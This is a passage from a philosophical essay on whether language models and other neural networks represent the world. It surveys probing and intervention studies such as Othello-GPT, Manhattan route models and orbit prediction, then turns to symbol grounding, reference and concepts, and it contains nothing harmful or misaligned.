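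Someone who says that a machine has the concept of a bottle makes two claims, and philosophers disagree mainly about the second. The first is that the machine has a component that it reuses whenever it deals with bottles. An engineer can check this by altering BOTTLE in the planning machine and seeing whether every plan that involves bottles changes accordingly. The result doesn't depend on her interests or the stance she chooses, and both Egan and Shea could accept it. The second claim is that the component is about bottles. For Shea, the machine's causal history can make this true. For Egan, it is a gloss that the causal facts constrain but do not fully determine. For Searle, the component's being about bottles exists only in the minds of the people who use the machine.

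## What do language models learn when a simple automaton defines the task?

Suppose a language model learns to predict what the tracking machine's ejector will do from long transcripts of camera results and ejector movements. We know the machine's eight states, so we can check whether anything inside the model corresponds to them. Nobody has such a list of states for ordinary text. Researchers have therefore trained small networks on board games, street routes and other tasks that a finite automaton can define. The networks receive only sequences of symbols and learn to predict the next one, without being told the states or the rules.

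An automaton reads each symbol once and keeps only its present state, whereas a transformer can consult the whole sequence at every prediction. A transformer could therefore predict the ejector by copying the camera result from three steps earlier, with nothing inside it like a row of three cells. This is consistent with the minimum number of states set by the Myhill–Nerode theorem, because the transcript already distinguishes every history from every other. Correct predictions therefore don't show that the network has formed the automaton's states.

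### A network trained on Othello moves

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The legal moves depend on the current board, which is the automaton's state. No single earlier move determines them, because a disc can change colour many times in a game.

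In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start. They did not tell the network, Othello-GPT, that the squares formed a grid, and they did not reward it for winning. On games outside its training data, its most probable next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy without all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still 0.02 per cent.

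### Reading the board from the activations

To find out whether the network's activations contained the board, the researchers used probes. They ran the network on many games and recorded the activations at one layer after each move. An ordinary program worked out the true board at the same moments. The researchers then trained a small classifier on most of these pairs to tell from the activations whether a square was black, white or empty, and tested it on the rest. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies the list of activations x by a table of weights W and turns the results into probabilities:

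p = softmax(Wx).

Linear probes were wrong about more than 20 per cent of squares at every layer. A slightly more complex probe, with one layer of units between input and output, was wrong about only 1.7 per cent at the best layer. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26 per cent on an untrained network.

The untrained network is an important control because the moves determine the board, so a powerful enough probe could work out the board from activations that only recorded the moves. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, cites a warning that complex probes may pick out features that the network doesn't use. Because the same probe failed on the untrained network, training must have made the board easier to read from the activations. But even a perfect probe would show only that the activations contained the information, not that the network used it.

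A probe's failure can also mislead. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the linear probes had failed because they were trained on the wrong categories. The network encoded squares as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. A direction in the activations that marks "mine" would mark black discs when Black is to move and white discs when White is to move, so no single direction separates black from white throughout the game. With the categories "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes classified up to 99.6 per cent of squares correctly.

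### Changing the board inside the network

To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues changed it. They gave Othello-GPT part of a game and chose one square, say E6, which held a white disc. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified E6 as black, repeated this at each later layer, and let the network finish its calculation. If the network relied on this information, it should now predict the moves that would be legal if E6 were black.

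The researchers compared the network's most probable moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors both the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it missed. Over 1,000 cases, the average fell from 2.68 errors without the change to 0.12 with it. In another 1,000 cases, using boards that no legal game could produce, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could therefore use combinations of squares that had never occurred in training, which is hard to explain if it stored whole positions.

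Nanda and colleagues achieved much the same result by adding a single list of numbers to the activations at each layer:

x′ = x + αd,

where d is the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" and α sets the size of the push. They could also erase a disc by pushing its square towards "empty", which reduced the average from 2.73 errors to 0.02.

An intervention of this kind shows that changing the activations changes the behaviour in a particular way, but it doesn't rule out the network having another method. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, Othello-GPT often had the right legal moves before the layer where its activations represented the complete board. As the board fills up, most of the remaining empty squares become legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Yet changing the board represented in the activations still changed the predictions late in the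 game, so the network seems to have used both methods.

### Harding's conditions

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property in a given task. The pattern must carry information about the property, the network must use that information to perform the task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. Researchers can test the first condition with a probe and the second by removing the information and checking whether performance suffers. To test the third, they can replace the pattern with the one for a wrong value and check whether the network makes the mistakes expected from that value.

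*Representation in large language models* proposes similar conditions, but requires only that behaviour stay stable when circumstances change slightly, not that it succeed. For example, someone who always holds a map upside down reliably gets lost, and does so because of what the map represents.

There is a strong case that Othello-GPT meets Harding's conditions. When researchers changed the network's internal record of square E6 from white to black, it predicted moves that would have been legal with E6 black, even though the moves in the transcript still made the square white. As when a worker removes a bottle from the tracking machine's belt, the record no longer matched the world, but here the experimenters had changed the record rather than the world.

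We can call the altered state false only if there is a reason it ought to match the transcript. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is a process of selection, as teleosemantic theories require. Training kept the weights that led to legal predictions, and the states for the squares contributed to those predictions by matching the true position. This gives the states a function in Shea's sense, although the outcome of a game is neither good nor bad for the network. The states represent a position in an abstract game that the rules define exactly, since the games were generated by computer and there was no physical board.

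### Routes through Manhattan

Predicting legal moves is weak evidence that a network tracks the state of its task. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until each column holds 1,000. A program that picks a column at random will choose a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions. Two different positions may also allow the same moves for hundreds of turns.

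They therefore designed two tests around longer continuations. In both, a network accepts a continuation if it gives every step a probability above 1 per cent. The compression test uses two sequences that lead to the same state. The researchers sample 30 continuations that the network accepts after one sequence and check whether it also accepts them after the other. A single disagreement counts as a failure. The distinction test uses sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the network accepts continuations that are possible from one state but impossible from the other.

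The researchers applied these tests to networks that had learned routes through Manhattan. To train one network, they took the start and end points of real taxi rides, worked out the shortest route for each ride on a map of 4,580 intersections, and wrote it as a string of compass directions. Another network learned from random walks through the same streets. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97 per cent of new pairs of places, and a linear probe could identify the current intersection from its activations 91 per cent of the time.

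The researchers also introduced detours by replacing the network's chosen turn with another possible one at random moments and letting it continue. They ran the same tests on two versions of Othello-GPT, one trained on random games and one on about 112,000 championship games. The last column shows how often the networks completed a route or game without an illegal step when each step had a 10 per cent chance of a random detour.

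| Training data | Legal next steps | Compression (1 is perfect) | Distinction, share of real differences found | Valid with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest taxi routes | Nearly 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Random walks in Manhattan | Nearly 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Championship Othello | 95% | 0.00 | 0.27 | 5% |
| Random legal Othello | 99.99% | 0.98 | 1.00 | 97% |

Low scores on the compression and distinction tests have more than one possible explanation. Championship players avoid many legal moves, and a network trained to predict their play may give such moves less than a 1 per cent chance even if it tracks the board perfectly. Earlier moves may also reveal something about the players' skill, which would justify different predictions for the same board. Bad scores on the detour test are harder to explain this way. A network that tracked its position in the city could identify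 the available streets after an unexpected turn, but the network trained on shortest routes usually chose a street that wasn't there. Even with detours at only one step in a hundred, about a third of its routes were invalid.

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. Their program started from the real intersections and added a false street only when a route required one. For the network trained on random walks, the map contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. When the researchers added random mistakes to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional random mistakes did not explain the errors in the network's map.

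However, the drawing does not depict anything inside the network. The method assumes that one fixed map lies behind all the routes, which may be false. Even when three in four turns were random detours, 74 per cent of the same network's routes were valid, so a network can navigate fairly robustly even if this method draws an incoherent map for it. The successful probes have the opposite problem. They found accurate information about location in the network trained on shortest routes, but that network often made different predictions after two routes to the same place, so other traces of the route must also have influenced its turns.

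### Learning a new task

Someone who has grasped the structure of one task should find it easier to learn another with the same structure. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* One of their automata was a row of up to five positions, with the moves "left", "right" and "stay". All the trained networks made only legal moves on the five-position version. The researchers then labelled each position 0 or 1 at random, trained the networks on a few labelled sequences, and checked whether they labelled other sequences correctly. Two sequences that end at the same position should get the same label, however different they look.

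The transformer scored 0.48 for treating equivalent sequences alike, on a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. An LSTM, an older kind of network that passes a running state from one symbol to the next, scored 0.78. On Othello, the trained transformer scored 0.70, no better than an untrained one.

This result is compatible with the interventions on Othello-GPT. Li and colleagues tested what the network used to predict moves, whereas the 2025 test measured what networks used when they learned a different task. Harding's conditions apply to one task at a time, so a state can be a representation in move prediction without playing that role in a new task.

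Vafa and colleagues trained Othello networks to output the whole board. The networks often got squares wrong, but the wrong board allowed exactly the same moves as the right one. The networks seem to have kept the distinctions that affected the next move more reliably than those that did not.

Vafa and colleagues link this to 2024 work by jylin04 and others, who concluded that a network trained on Othello relied on a "bag of heuristics" instead of one procedure for working out the board. For example, one rule might assign B4 to the player if the latest move was A4, B4 held an opponent's disc and C4 holds one of the player's own. Another rule would cover the same pattern one row down, whereas a programmer would write a single rule for all squares and directions.

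*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) also supports the case for a board model. It trained seven language models on Othello and reported up to 99 per cent accuracy in matching their internal features to the board without labelled examples. The models had learned very similar features. This is good evidence that language models reliably learn information about the board, but either separate local rules or a general procedure could produce that information, so the two findings are compatible.

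### Planets and ellipses

For their most striking test, Vafa and colleagues used planetary orbits. They simulated 10 million solar systems with Newton's laws and trained a transformer of 109 million parameters to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

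F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The predicted forces were poor. The researchers also ran a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. For five samples of solar systems it found five different formulas, including one in which the force depended only on the cosine of a cosine of a mass. When they gave the same program predictions from a model that had access to the true masses, positions and speeds, it found Newton's law each time.

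A program of this kind always returns a formula, and the odd ones may just be the best fit to a disorderly set of errors, so they do not mean that the network calculated cosines of cosines. The experiment does show that predicting orbits accurately did not give the network a ready way to calculate forces.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues investigated why in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026). The earlier network had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so it began training with no information about which bins were close together. The researchers found that it never fully learned this. They therefore trained new transformers on the coordinates themselves, adding noise to the inputs so that small errors would not build up, and varied how many past positions each network could use.

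Under Newton's laws, two positions are enough. If a(t) is the planet's acceleration due to gravity and Δt is a short interval,

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt².

A network given only two past positions needs something like the gravitational force to predict well, while a network given a hundred can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. In the two-position network, linear probes could recover the force almost exactly (R² of about 0.999, where 1 is perfect), but the dimensions of the ellipse less well (about 0.9). In the hundred-position network, R² was about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the ellipse.

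Liu and colleagues relied on probes alone, so they showed that the information was present but not that the networks used it. Their set-up was also simpler than the original, with one planet and a single time interval. Still, the result changes how we should interpret the earlier failure. The shape of the ellipse and the planet's place and direction on it determine its whole future path, so a network that tracks them has all it needs for the prediction task. Such a network also predicted more accurately than the network with two positions. Force matters only for questions that the training sequences never covered. If we want a network to represent force, training it on a wider range of tasks may work better than training it on more orbits.

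### Skipping the intermediate states

An automaton takes a thousand steps to read a thousand inputs, but a transformer may have only a dozen layers. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) showed how a transformer can still give the right answers. Consider a gate on the bottling line that switches between two lanes when it receives the signal 1 and stays put when it receives 0. Given the signals 1, 0, 1, 1, an automaton makes four moves. A transformer can instead add up the signals and determine from the odd total, 3, that the gate has changed lanes, without computing the gate's position after each earlier signal.

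Few automata are this easy, but a more general shortcut works for all of them. Each input can be treated as a function that turns any present state into the next one. If f, g and h are the functions for three successive inputs, their combined effect doesn't depend on how we group them:

(h ∘ g) ∘ f = h ∘ (g ∘ f).

A network can therefore combine neighbouring inputs into pairs, the pairs into fours, and so on. A sequence of 1,024 inputs takes ten rounds instead of 1,024 steps. The paper proves that transformers can imitate any finite automaton in this way, with a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the sequence length. For many automata, a fixed number of layers is enough for any length.

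Ordinary training produced shortcuts for a wide variety of automata, but the shortcuts were fragile and often failed on sequences longer than those in training. Networks learned to go through the states one by one when they had to write out intermediate results, as reasoning models do.

Shortcuts make representations harder to find. A probe for the gate's lane might find nothing in the middle layers, because those layers may instead encode the combined effect of a block of signals, such as "signals five to eight change the lane". This is still information about the gate, and if the network uses it and it can be wrong, it meets Harding's conditions just as a record of the lane would. The automaton's table lists the states that matter for the task, but a network that performs the task may represent something else from which those states follow.

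In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), Li, Guo and Andreas examined how language models learn to keep track of objects that change places. An example is giving the final order of three bottles in a row after a list of swaps. The models learned one of two methods. One combined the swaps in groups, much like the general shortcut. The other used whether the number of swaps was odd or even to rule out impossible orders, then combined swaps to choose among the rest. Three bottles have six possible orders, for example, and an odd number of swaps can lead to only three of them. A heuristic can therefore be part of a method that tracks the state. Models that learned the first method tended to cope better with longer sequences.

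Sometimes even a perfect observer can't know the state. If a hidden part of the filler can be in three conditions, the bottles coming out may show only that one condition is more likely than another. The best an observer can do is hold a probability for each condition and revise all three after every bottle. If b(i) is the probability of condition i, and P(j, x | i) is the chance that the part moves from condition i to condition j while producing the observation x, the new probability is

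b′(j) = Σᵢ b(i)P(j, x | i) / P(x),

where P(x) is the probability of the observation given the old beliefs. Three probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle, so each history of observations has its own place there.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in Their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from such hidden processes. For one process with three hidden conditions, the possible points form a fractal in the triangle, and a linear regression from the network's activations to the correct probabilities reproduced it. In another process, some histories gave the same chances for the next symbol but different chances for later ones, and the activations still distinguished them. The Othello networks of 2025, by contrast, tended to lose distinctions that did not affect the next move. Like a probe, a regression can show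 that the activations contain information but not that the network uses it. Still, a pattern this specific is unlikely to be an accident of the method.

### Can many local rules represent a whole?

A network that updates a board through hundreds of local rules can represent the whole board if the rest of the network uses the resulting states in the same way, whichever rule produced them. Similarly, the tracking machine represents a row of three bottles with three separate bits and doesn't need a further part to represent the row.

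By this standard, the Othello-GPT trained on random games represents the position. Its activations carry information about every square. Experimenters can change one encoded square at a time, and the model's predictions change to fit the new board, even when no game could produce it. The model almost always predicts the same continuations for different games that reach the same board. It also exploits a structural correspondence, since its predictions depend on the relations among the encoded squares, just as legal moves depend on the arrangement of the discs.

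The network trained on shortest taxi routes may represent local facts, such as which streets leave a certain corner, but nobody has changed its recorded location to see whether its turns change to match. Its failures after detours make it unlikely that it has a single, consistent map of the city. There is good evidence that the orbit networks of 2026 contain the relevant information, but no evidence yet that they use it.

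Representing a position is easier than representing the rules of the game. If Othello-GPT has one rule for discs trapped next to A4 and an unrelated rule for discs trapped next to H6, it may keep its representation of the board up to date without any component that represents trapping in general. Evidence that it uses many local rules therefore counts only weakly against its representing the board, but much more strongly against its having a concept of a trapped disc.

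## Do language models represent the things they write about?

Othello-GPT represents positions in an abstract game, which the moves in a transcript completely determine. Text about assembly lines describes equipment that exists whether or not anyone writes about it. A language model that completes "After the filler, the bottles go to the" with "capper" may have a state that tracks the order of stations in factories, or one that tracks which words usually follow such phrases. Either state would produce the same word, because people who write about factories mostly get the order right.

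### The dictionary problem

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols inside a computer could mean anything except to the people who interpret them. He imagined trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where each definition leads to more Chinese characters and never to an actual bottle or horse. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem, and he was thinking of programs that handle symbols according to rules, as the planning machine does. A language model computes with lists of numbers instead, but Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that it faces the same difficulty. Its list for "bottle" may be close to its list for "jar" because the two words occur in similar sentences, but that doesn't connect either list to actual bottles or jars.

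Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, conclude that a system that learns only from form cannot learn meaning, even in principle. They define form as marks, bytes or sounds, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker wants to communicate. They imagine two people on separate islands who exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to imitate one of them in small talk. Then one islander invents a catapult and describes it. Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail here, because it has never encountered a catapult and has no earlier messages about one to imitate.

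Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a clever enough octopus could form hypotheses about what lies behind the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. They point to the transformers that learned, from symbols alone, to track the probable state of a hidden process. This is a good answer to the claim that text carries too little information, but it doesn't show that the octopus represents catapults, which Goldstein and Levinstein leave as an open question.

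The question is hard partly because people use "grounding" to mean connecting a word with sights and movements, with other words, with what two speakers have in common, or with a store of facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that all of these connect one representation with another, so we can still ask how the second one got its meaning. Only a connection between a state and the thing it is about, which they call referential grounding, keeps that question from arising again.

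To separate referential grounding from sensory experience, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of any recording. The network would link the word "apple" with the look of apples and the movements of eating one, but it would have interacted with apples no more than a language model has. It would only have much richer records of other people's interactions with them. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding.

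Harnad would not accept this. His *Language Writ Large* (2024) distinguishes direct grounding, through the senses and action, from indirect grounding, through verbal description. On his view, descriptions can teach new words only to someone who has already connected some words with things.

### What a text predictor is for

The philosopher Patrick Butlin gave a different reason for scepticism in 2021. He started from the theory that what a state represents depends on its function, and added that the parts of a designed system get their functions from the purpose of the whole system. The purpose of GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, was to continue text. To do that it needed to represent words, their order and the statistics of their use, so Butlin concluded that it represented the word "rash" but not rashes.

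GPT-3 could also answer trivia questions, such as who was king of England before John. Butlin thought that a state registering how common certain sentences are would explain the right answer just as well as a state registering who succeeded whom. A state of the first kind would also explain why such a model can be expected to repeat popular misconceptions. People later used GPT-3 as a source of facts, but Butlin held that a system's use has no bearing on what its states represent unless that use influenced how the system was made.

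Butlin contrasted GPT-3 with a chatbot for medical triage, which questions patients and advises them where to seek help. To do this well, the chatbot would probably build a record of each patient, including, say, a red patch on the calf. If the patient had no such patch, the record would be false and the advice might be bad. The chatbot could therefore represent rashes even though it took in and produced only text. On this argument, GPT-3 fails to represent the things it writes about because of its purpose, not because it lacks senses.

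This can look like what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, which is inferring what a model does from its training objective alone. That inference would be wrong even for a model with no later training. Natural selection favours animals that leave offspring, and it produced eyes that can see. Likewise, training on prediction may produce a network that can translate or solve mathematical problems.

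Butlin doesn't commit the fallacy, since he grants that GPT-3 could do many things and denies only that these abilities determine what its states are about. But the eye example also raises a problem for his inference from the purpose of the whole system to what its parts represent. A frog's visual cells help it have offspring by detecting food, and they represent food or small moving things, not offspring. A state in a language model might similarly help it predict text by tracking something in the world. Goldstein and Levinstein make this point with physics textbooks, whose next words are easier to predict for a system that has represented some physics.

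If, however, most people who write about bottling wrongly believed that labels go on before caps, training on their text would reward a state that matched the mistake and penalise one that matched what factories do. Wherever common usage differs from the truth, training to predict text rewards matching the usage, which supports Butlin. But when writers report what they have observed, the facts explain the text, so tracking the facts is a good way to predict reports not yet written. For many states of a model that has learned only to predict, I doubt there is a definite answer to whether they represent the facts or common usage. Their content may be no more determinate than that of the frog's signal, which could mean "fly" or "food".

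### Training that rewards true answers

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that later training can give a model's states the function of tracking the facts. When people rank a model's answers, they generally prefer true ones to false ones. Training on these rankings strengthens the states that lead to true answers, and so gives them that function. For example, if people marked down the answer that labels go on before caps, training would preserve a state that matched real factories because it matched them. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière also concede that some models can achieve grounding in limited domains without this training. They do not claim that any of these models understands language or has a conception of truth.

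People reward what they believe, so if the raters share the writers' mistake about labels, their rankings will reinforce it. Butlin's argument then applies again, except that the function is now to produce what raters approve of rather than likely text. A defender can reply that raters often check their answers, and that when they do, the truth explains their approval. Training on problems with checkable answers doesn't need raters, since a computer program either passes its tests or fails them. But that training gives a model states whose functions concern programs and numbers, not bottles.

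Later training also starts from a network that already has most of its internal organisation. To apply the argument to assembly lines, researchers would have to find a state that carries information about assembly lines and show that later training kept or changed that state because of its accuracy. General facts about how companies train chatbots make this plausible but do not establish it for any particular state.

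### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, defend a more limited claim, about a model's words and not its internal states. If ants crawling through sand happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", they have said nothing. Now suppose a student called Luke texts the same sentence to someone, having read it in the only article about Peano he has ever seen. Luke has said something false about Peano, since Gödel proved this, even though Luke knows nothing true about Peano that would identify him. His word refers to Peano because he got it from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

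A language model that reads the same article and repeats the mistake is like Luke in this respect. People used the words in its input to refer to things, and those words keep that history even if the model has no access to it. Mandelkern and Linzen think the crucial question is whether a model belongs to the community that uses the words. They take its ordinary way of conversing as some evidence that it does, but don't claim to have a decisive argument.

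Luke also intends to use the name as the article did. Saul Kripke, who developed the historical account of names, made this intention a condition for passing on a reference. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that externalism doesn't remove this condition. Externalism shows that someone who knows almost nothing about Peano can intend to refer to him, but not that someone can refer to him without intending to. Millière and Buckner describe two replies. Koch proposes that a model's design can replace the intention, because it ensures that the model goes on using words as its training text did. Pepp drops the condition and allows that mechanical repetition can pass on a reference.

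If Pepp is right, words inherit reference so easily that their reference shows little about the model. A photocopy of Luke's message is also about Peano, but no one thinks the photocopier represents him. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) likewise finds that an inherited history connects a model's words with earlier human uses but leaves something underdescribed. Mandelkern and Linzen themselves distinguish whether a model's words refer from whether the model itself refers. When a chatbot prints "the capper is stuck", the word "capper" may well refer to cappers, regardless of what is inside the chatbot.

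### Evidence from inside the models

Goldstein and Levinstein look for representations in a model's activations. They take five conditions for representation from different philosophical theories and argue that language models meet all of them. The activations must carry information about the world, cause the model's behaviour, take part in something like ordinary reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and have arisen through selection.

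There is plenty of evidence that language models' internal states carry information. Probes recovered the locations of places and the dates of events from the activations of Meta's Llama 2. Other researchers broke down the activations of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet into recurring features without deciding beforehand what to look for. They found thousands that people could interpret, including features for particular entities and for errors in computer code.

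As evidence of causal efficacy, Goldstein and Levinstein cite researchers who traced how another Anthropic model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, produced its outputs. When it wrote verse, features for a rhyming word became active before it wrote the line ending in that word. The same core features were active for the same idea in English, French and Chinese, and separate parts of the network turned the result into a particular language. These shared features count against the view that each state tracks only one word, but a state could still track a pattern of use that a word shares with its translations.

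The condition on reasoning comes from Jerry Fodor, who required representations to affect behaviour in ways that make sense given their content. In one experiment, GPT-4 read stories about home-made objects, such as a bundle of cloth on a stick, and judged whether they were mops. Like people, it gave more weight to an object's physical structure and how someone used it than to what its maker had intended. The experimenters had only GPT-4's answers as evidence, so they did not conclude that it had a causal model of mops. Goldstein and Levinstein also report that some models that had learned "A is B" could not infer "B is A", and that models of GPT-4o's generation failed on simple variants of a well-known logic puzzle.

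An experiment on colours with GPT-3, which had learned only from text, has been cited as evidence that language models mirror the structure of the world. Researchers gave GPT-3 sixty colour names, each paired with a code for the amounts of red, green and blue in the colour. Orange, for example, is (255, 165, 0). All the pairs came from one part of the spectrum, and GPT-3 then had to name colours from another part. The exact name was among its three most probable answers 34 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent when the researchers had paired names and codes at random.

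GPT-3's training text probably contained many colour codes, so it might have memorised the answers. The researchers therefore shifted all the codes systematically, keeping the relations among the colours intact. The new pairings of colour and code were unlikely to appear in any text, and GPT-3 scored 36 per cent on them.

### Memory or representation?

Cameron Yetman, in *Representation in large language models*, uses this result to argue against the view that language models work like huge look-up tables. A table of ordinary colour codes would not help with the shifted ones. Othello-GPT's success with openings left out of its training data also counts against that view. Yetman argues that representation is the best remaining explanation in such cases.

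He also finds an ambiguity in the well-known description of language models as "stochastic parrots" that stitch words together according to probabilities. This may mean only that a model produces likely combinations of words, which describes its task and is compatible with any method of performing it. Or it may mean that the model retrieves combinations it has memorised. Only this stronger claim is an alternative to the view that models represent what they write about, and the colour experiment is evidence against it.

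A sceptic could suggest a looser kind of table, which treats similar inputs alike. A translation program might store "kitten" with the French *chaton*, and give the same answer for "kitty" because the two words share pairs of letters. Yetman replies that the program would then be comparing new words with stored representations of spelling, so the sceptic has only described one way representation might work. The reply succeeds, but it shows how little it takes to count as a representation in this debate, since the program represents letters and has nothing that stands for cats. Yetman is explicitly neutral on whether language models represent the world or only features of text.

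Goldstein and Levinstein need to rule out the possibility that a language model's states represent patterns in word use rather than the things the words describe, and they have to rely mainly on their selection condition to do so. In the colour experiment, the relations among GPT-3's states match the relations among colours, but they also match patterns in how people use colour words, from which GPT-3 learned them. Information and causal influence don't settle which of the two a state represents either, since a state can carry information about both.

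Their argument for selection, which also came up in the case of Othello-GPT, is that training keeps whatever lowers the model's error. They admit that changes to weights in training aren't random, unlike genetic mutations, but reasonably think this makes no difference. But Butlin inferred from this kind of success, lower error in predicting text, that the content was text. Selection shows that the states have some function, but not that it concerns colours. This is the weakest of the five arguments, and it needs support from later training of the kind Coelho Mollo and Millière describe.

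The evidence also comes from many systems, including GPT-3, GPT-4, Llama 2, two versions of Claude and small networks trained on a single task. A representation of an assembly line would have to be a state, or a group of states, that met all the conditions in one model. None of these experiments looked for such a state. They make it likely that large models represent a good deal about some things, but a claim that they represent any particular thing in a factory would need separate evidence.

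### A model at the controls

In a post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that language models have become more multimodal since 2023 and that developers more often embed them in systems that use tools, which are programs the model can operate by writing a command. Goldstein and Levinstein mention Google's PaLM-E, which joined a language model to a robotic arm and could pick out a bag of potato chips from other objects on request.

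Suppose that engineers connect a chatbot to a real bottling line. Sensors send it messages such as "step 212: camera, fail", and it answers with commands such as "eject at step 215". A crack in a bottle changes the message, the message changes the model's activations, and the activations determine whether the bottle goes into the bin. The model now has causal connections in both directions with particular bottles, which no training text could have given it, so its words are connected to more than other words.

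Harnad could still object that the camera's program tells the cracked bottles from the sound ones, while the chatbot only receives the word "fail". Sending the chatbot the pictures would answer much of this objection, because it would then have to sort the bottles itself.

Butlin's argument is harder to answer than it looks. Connecting a finished network to a factory doesn't alter the network, so on his account running the line is only a use someone has found for it, not its function. But the complete controller, with its instructions and tools, does have that function, because the engineers built it to run the line. I think this is enough to give some of the network's states functions concerning bottles. Similarly, the sensor machine's light detector acquired the function of signalling bottles when an engineer chose it for the machine, even if its manufacturer never thought about bottles.

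Anyone who finds this too generous can ask for further training on the bottling line itself. If the engineers reward commands that remove cracked bottles and leave good ones on the belt, the model has the resulting states because of what happened to real bottles. Writers' habits and raters' opinions play no part, provided that there is a reliable check of which bottles were cracked.

The controller might also give a bottle a name, such as B17, and use it in later messages. No community has already used this name for the bottle, so the model cannot have inherited its reference. Millière and Buckner discuss a similar puzzle, raised by Lederman and Mahowald, about models that name parts of pictures they have drawn with typed characters. If a new name requires an intention to refer, we also need to know whether the model has one. The sensors identify which bottle the name would belong to, but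 they don't establish whether the model has that intention.

Ejecting the right bottles is weak evidence that the chatbot remembers or represents them, because it could do this just by copying the camera's earlier results into its commands. Its states might then represent entries in a log rather than bottles.

A faulty camera would help to show whether a model tracks log entries or the bottles they describe. Suppose a technician sends the message "the lens was scratched at step 210; ignore its results since then". The log still contains the entry "step 212: camera, fail", so a model that tracked only entries would eject the bottle. A model that tracked bottles should treat that bottle's condition as unknown and have it inspected again, but still be able to report the camera's result. Researchers could then look for separate states for the entry and the bottle. Changing the state for the bottle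 should affect whether the model ejects it, counts it as waste and orders a replacement, but not the model's report of the entry.

If the model passed, we would have good reason to say that it represents bottles as well as messages about them. It could pass without a state that represents the assembly line as a whole, because none of these decisions depends on one.

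## Do language models have concepts or only use the words?

A chatbot can explain why filling comes before capping and how a jam at the labeller affects the stations behind it, even if it has never run an assembly line. The tracking machine does its part of the work but can't explain any of it. The chatbot's explanations might come from concepts, since explaining seems to require the abilities that philosophers connect with concepts, such as combining ideas and seeing what follows from them. But they might come only from a thorough knowledge of how people use words like "filler" and "capper", because a language model learns from far more text about factories than anyone could read.

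### New combinations

In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could not explain why anyone who understands "the filler feeds the capper" also understands "the capper feeds the filler". A network might learn both sentences, but nothing in its design guaranteed that if it learned one, it would learn the other. Their argument is closely related to the generality constraint, which requires a thinker to be able to recombine the parts of her thoughts.

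In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested people and neural networks on made-up languages, in which one word might stand for a red circle and another might mean "three times". After a few examples, people carried out new combinations of the words correctly about 81 per cent of the time. A small transformer trained on many such languages, each with different meanings, did about as well and made some of the same mistakes, while GPT-4 did worse. But the trained network failed completely on a standard test that required longer sequences than those in its training, and critics later found that it also failed on small variations. The experiment shows that a network can learn to recombine parts without built-in symbols, but not that it can do so outside the range of its training.

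Lake and Baroni judged the network by its answers. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for reusable parts inside three Anthropic models, Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 4.5. They took the idea of a global workspace from neuroscience, where it means a small shared store whose contents many separate brain processes can use.

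Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction in the activations for each token in the model's vocabulary. Let h be the activations at one layer and h_final the activations at the last layer, from which the model calculates the next token. The researchers worked out how small changes in h would affect h_final, both at the same position in the text and at later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand texts:

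J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h.

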